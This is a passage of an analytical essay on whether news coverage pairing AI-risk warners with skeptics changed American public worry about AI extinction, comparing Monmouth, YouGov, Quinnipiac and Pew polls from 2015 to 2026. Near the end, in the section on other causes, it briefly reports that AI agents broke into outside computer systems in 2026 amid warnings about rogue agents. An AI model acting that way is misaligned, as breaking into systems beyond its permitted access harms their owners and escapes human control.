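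They interpreted this with the social amplification of risk framework, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988. In this framework, people hear about a danger through journalists, scientists, officials and friends, who may make it seem larger or smaller by repeating it, dramatizing it or leaving it out. People then act on the danger as they perceive it, and their actions can have effects far beyond the original harm. For example, if a factory leak injures nobody but scares buyers away from nearby farms, the farmers' losses and any new safety laws are secondary effects.

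Public concern about a risk often starts with an accident, but Neri and Cozman concluded that experts who took public positions, rather than actual disasters, were the "real movers" of the perception of AI risk. They count new companies and institutes among the secondary effects. Their "experts" apparently include famous people who did no AI research, since they cite the BBC's story on Hawking.

This is evidence that the warnings had an effect, but not that pairing them with skeptics did. The change on Twitter began more than a year before Zuckerberg publicly called Musk's fear hysterical, and almost three years before their exchange of July 2017. The BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter below Hawking's warning, but nobody seems to have compared tweets about stories that quoted a skeptic with tweets about stories that didn't. Tweets also measure attention better than belief, because someone who shared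 Hawking's warning to mock it helped link AI with extinction as much as someone who was frightened by it.

### Worry in 2015 and 2023

Polls are a better guide to belief, but comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys were done only once, according to Our World in Data. GovAI's review of the polls, *What does the public think about AI*, finds mixed evidence on whether attitudes are changing. Questions that a pollster has repeated in the same words are therefore the most useful.

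Monmouth University asked the only repeated poll question that covers the years of the celebrity quarrels: how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Its pollsters phoned 1,005 American adults from 30 March to 2 April 2015, four months after Hawking's warning, and put the same question to 805 adults from 26 to 30 January 2023 (Monmouth University, 2023).

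| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |
| AI would do more harm than good to society | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |

The 11-point rise in existential worry is probably too large to be sampling error, even with the 2023 poll's 5.7-point margin of error. The other opinions hardly moved. General pessimism about AI is also much older than the famous warnings. In 1987, 39% of Americans told another pollster that AI would do more harm than good. Something seems to have raised worry about survival in particular, and eight years of warnings about it are an obvious possible cause.

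The release of ChatGPT is another possible cause of the rise in worry. OpenAI had released it two months before Monmouth's 2023 poll, and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. Monmouth has no data between 2015 and 2023, so worry might have climbed steadily, or stayed flat for years and jumped in the last few weeks before the 2023 poll. It might also have fallen after the Musk and Zuckerberg exchange and then risen again.

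Monmouth also compared people by how much they had heard about recent developments in AI. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried that AI could threaten human existence, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If the news had been frightening or reassuring people, those who had missed it would probably have differed more from the rest. The fear among people who had heard nothing must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from films.

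Education complicates this comparison. College graduates were more than twice as likely as people who had stopped at high school to have heard a lot about AI, and only 28% of graduates were worried, against 54% of the high school group. Despite being more educated on average, people who had heard a lot were no less worried than the sample as a whole, so the news may have raised their worry a little. But only about 120 people in the sample had heard a lot, too few to be sure. In 2023 Monmouth again found similar levels of worry among those who followed AI news closely and those who didn't.

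### Worry since 2023

The polling firm YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), soon after technology leaders called for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the result for late 2024, and the later figures come from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

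| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The question's wording stayed the same, but its place in the survey changed. In April 2023 it was the last of three questions. In April 2026 it came after many questions about AI, directly after one on whether to trust AI or military leaders with deadly force. YouGov has also found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, but that figure doesn't belong in the series because the question didn't specify AI.

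Concern about AI fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, when news stories were setting Hinton and Bengio against LeCun. The drop is consistent with the pairings calming people down, but also with the alarm of spring 2023 wearing off, as alarm usually does.

The recovery is harder to connect with either warnings or pairings. Concern was still at 37% in March 2025 and had reached 45% by April 2026, around when a Canadian research center asked why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. But Americans had become more pessimistic about AI in general, and the share who expected it to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 46% in April 2026. Fear of extinction probably rose along with this general pessimism, whereas in the Monmouth polls it rose alone.

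According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the warnings and pairings had reached everyone and affected everyone in the same way, concern would have risen among conservatives too. Perhaps the two groups saw different coverage, or liberals had other reasons to turn against AI companies.

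Extinction is also far from people's main concern about AI. In the April 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about the end of the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs.

### The missing polls of 2017

Pollsters asked very little about existential risk in the years when Musk and Zuckerberg were quarreling. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) describes a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 Americans from April 2017, three months before the exchange, in which 71% supported national regulation of AI. *Artificial intelligence sparks hope, fear shows US poll* (Inquirer Technology, 2018) describes a Gallup poll from after the exchange, in which 79% thought AI's effects had been mostly or very positive, while 73% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. The two polls covered different topics,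 so comparing them can't show whether opinion changed after the exchange.

No one seems to have asked the general public whether it agreed with Musk or Zuckerberg. The closest is a survey by Blind, an anonymous discussion app for employees, which asked people at large American technology companies which of the two they supported. HackerNoon published the results. Of more than 700 participants, 52% supported Musk and 48% supported Zuckerberg, but the AI experts among them favored Zuckerberg by 60% to 40%.

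An even pairing fits both results fairly well. But the participants chose to take part, some worked for Facebook or Tesla, and the published results don't give the number of AI experts. Participants also reported whom they supported, not what they believed, so a vote for Musk might have meant only that someone disliked Facebook.

In April 2019, 57% of 1,004 registered voters agreed that AI was a "threat to the human race" (Palmer, 2019, *Poll of 1,004 U.S. voters found that 57 percent believe AI is a 'threat to humanity'*). Although this poll fell between the Monmouth polls that found 44% and 55%, it does not show that concern had peaked by 2019, because the wording differed and calling something a threat is easier than saying that one worries about it.

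### How much the wording matters

Asking a different question can change poll results more than years of news coverage. Eleven days after YouGov found 46% concerned about the end of the human race, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults. It found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects and only 9% thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The next month, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity, according to HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*. The same person could truthfully say that AI poses risks to humanity, that they are concerned about human extinction in the distant future, and that they don't worry much about either from day to day.

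Polls about likelihood vary just as widely. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told Yahoo and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (quoted in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months, since responses to YouGov's repeated question show no such drop.

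Jain's title comes from the finding that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" seems too strong, because voters, like many AI researchers, can take the risk of extinction seriously and still put nearer worries, such as rent and wages, first. But the finding suggests that many people hold their belief in this risk loosely, and such beliefs shift easily with the wording of a question.

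### The polls of September 2026

The warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger that September came closest to testing what happens when the news carries warnings with little reply from skeptics. Several pollsters surveyed the public. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributed the results of a Politico poll to AI leaders' own warnings.

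"Terrified" overstates these polls, since people can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified of it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had a milder headline about Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. A reporter would also need an earlier poll that asked the same question to credit the warnings with changing opinion.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is far above YouGov's 45% in April, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than YouGov's "will cause the end". On a question Quinnipiac had also asked in March, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share had changed little, so the September news had apparently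 not altered people's general view of AI. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Two YouGov publications offer better signs of a change. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. If worry did jump that month, the cause could have been the absence of skeptics or just how prominent the warnings were. To tell which, researchers would need a similar burst of warnings with skeptics in every story.

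### Three explanations

The polls can be compared with three accounts of what the pairings did. Critics say that putting a skeptic next to every warner held worry down by making the danger look merely disputed. A second account is that pairings raised worry, because the norm of balance gave warners coverage they would not otherwise have had. The third is that pairings reflected a real dispute and had little effect of their own.

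| Effect of the pairings | Worry from 2015 to 2018 should have | People who followed AI news should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Held worry down | Stayed low or fallen | Less worried than others |
| Raised worry | Risen | More worried than others |
| Little effect | Followed products, jobs and the general mood | About as worried as others |

The polls count against any strong version of the critics' account. In 2015, 44% of Americans were already worried that AI could threaten human existence, though most had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments. By 2023, the share who were worried had risen to 55%, so most people had not concluded from Pinker and Zuckerberg that there was nothing to fear. No poll can rule out a weaker version, in which worry might have reached, say, 65% if reporters had left the skeptics out.

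The Twitter evidence and the Monmouth rise support the second account, but only its claim that the warnings reached the public, not that the pairings helped them do so. Musk and Hawking made headlines in 2014 without a famous opponent, so they hardly needed one to get attention. However, Zuckerberg's reply in July 2017 brought Musk's warning back into the news and may have brought it additional readers.

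Of the three possibilities, it seems most likely that the pairing had little effect on public opinion. This fits best with Monmouth's finding that worry didn't depend on how much people had heard about AI, and with the parallel rise of extinction fears and general gloom after 2024. But it is also the easiest possibility to support with rough data, because a national poll can't distinguish a small effect from none. If reading a pairing made people five percentage points less likely to worry, and a fifth of adults read one, national worry would fall by one point. Monmouth's 2023 poll could easily have missed a change of five points.

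The pairing might also move readers in opposite directions and leave the average level of worry unchanged. A story about Hinton and LeCun might worry a reader who had assumed that no serious scientist feared AI, and reassure one who had assumed that all of them did.

The third account's other claim, that the dispute was real, has to be checked against surveys of AI researchers, not polls of the public.

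### Other causes

The country had no group that was unexposed to the coverage, as an experiment's control group would be. By 2023, 91% of Americans had heard of AI, up from 70% in 2015. Even people who read no AI news could have heard Hawking's warning from a friend or a comedian, which may be why they were as worried as people who did read it. If so, the similar levels of worry show only that the message had spread.

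Personal experience of AI may also affect public opinion. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about it causing human extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make people more aware of what it might do, or people who find AI fascinating may both use it more and think more about its dangers. Many frequent users are also optimistic about AI. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, while 27% expected a negative one.

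Fear for jobs explains some of the recent trend but not all of it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Concern about extinction was also higher in that period than in 2024. But among employed people in YouGov's polls, the share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising again. That share then rose to 41% by April 2026.

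Events in 2026 make the latest polls even harder to interpret. Quinnipiac's pollsters said their poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that year. Someone who became worried in September may have been reacting to Coxon, to the break-ins or to both. In the period Neri and Cozman studied, up to 2018, it was reasonable to say that people rather than disasters had moved opinion, but by 2026 there were incidents to react to.

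Public worry about AI may also lead to more of these pairings. Editors who know their readers are worried will commission more stories about AI, and reporters who need two sides will call a warner and a skeptic. Worry and pairings would then rise together even if neither speaker persuaded anyone.

A poll already under way when a quarrel broke out would help measure the quarrel's effect, because pollsters could compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. No such poll seems to exist for 25 July 2017, the day Musk said that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. Even such a poll would mix the effects of Musk's warning and Zuckerberg's answer. To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare readers of newspapers that printed only the warning with readers of newspapers that printed both.

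### What people think the experts believe

Several studies compare the public's views on AI with those of experts, but they do not measure how much the public thinks experts agree. The best known is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its 2024 surveys found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. On jobs, 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were extremely or very concerned, though the two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information.

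In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when they asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge 71 possible uses and effects of AI. The experts saw less risk and more benefit.

Neither study tested whether the public knew about these gaps in belief. An American who is more concerned than excited may think that most experts feel the same way, or may know that they don't and distrust them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People with that attitude might discount Zuckerberg's reassurance because he sells AI, or Coxon's warning because he used to help build it.

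Pew's numbers also don't show that the public is wrong about existential risk, because Pew asked about AI in daily life. An expert can be excited about better medical diagnosis and still put the chance of extinction at 5%. The share of the public that was more concerned than excited rose from about four in ten in 2021 and 2022 to about half in 2023, but as with Monmouth, both ChatGPT's release and a new round of warnings came between the polls.

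False balance could therefore have done the harm critics describe without showing up in these polls. If AI stories worked like the balanced article in Cook and colleagues' climate experiment, readers would have a distorted picture of what AI researchers believe without becoming more or less worried. Pollsters could check for this by asking people every year what they think those researchers believe, but it is too late to do so for 2014 to 2018.
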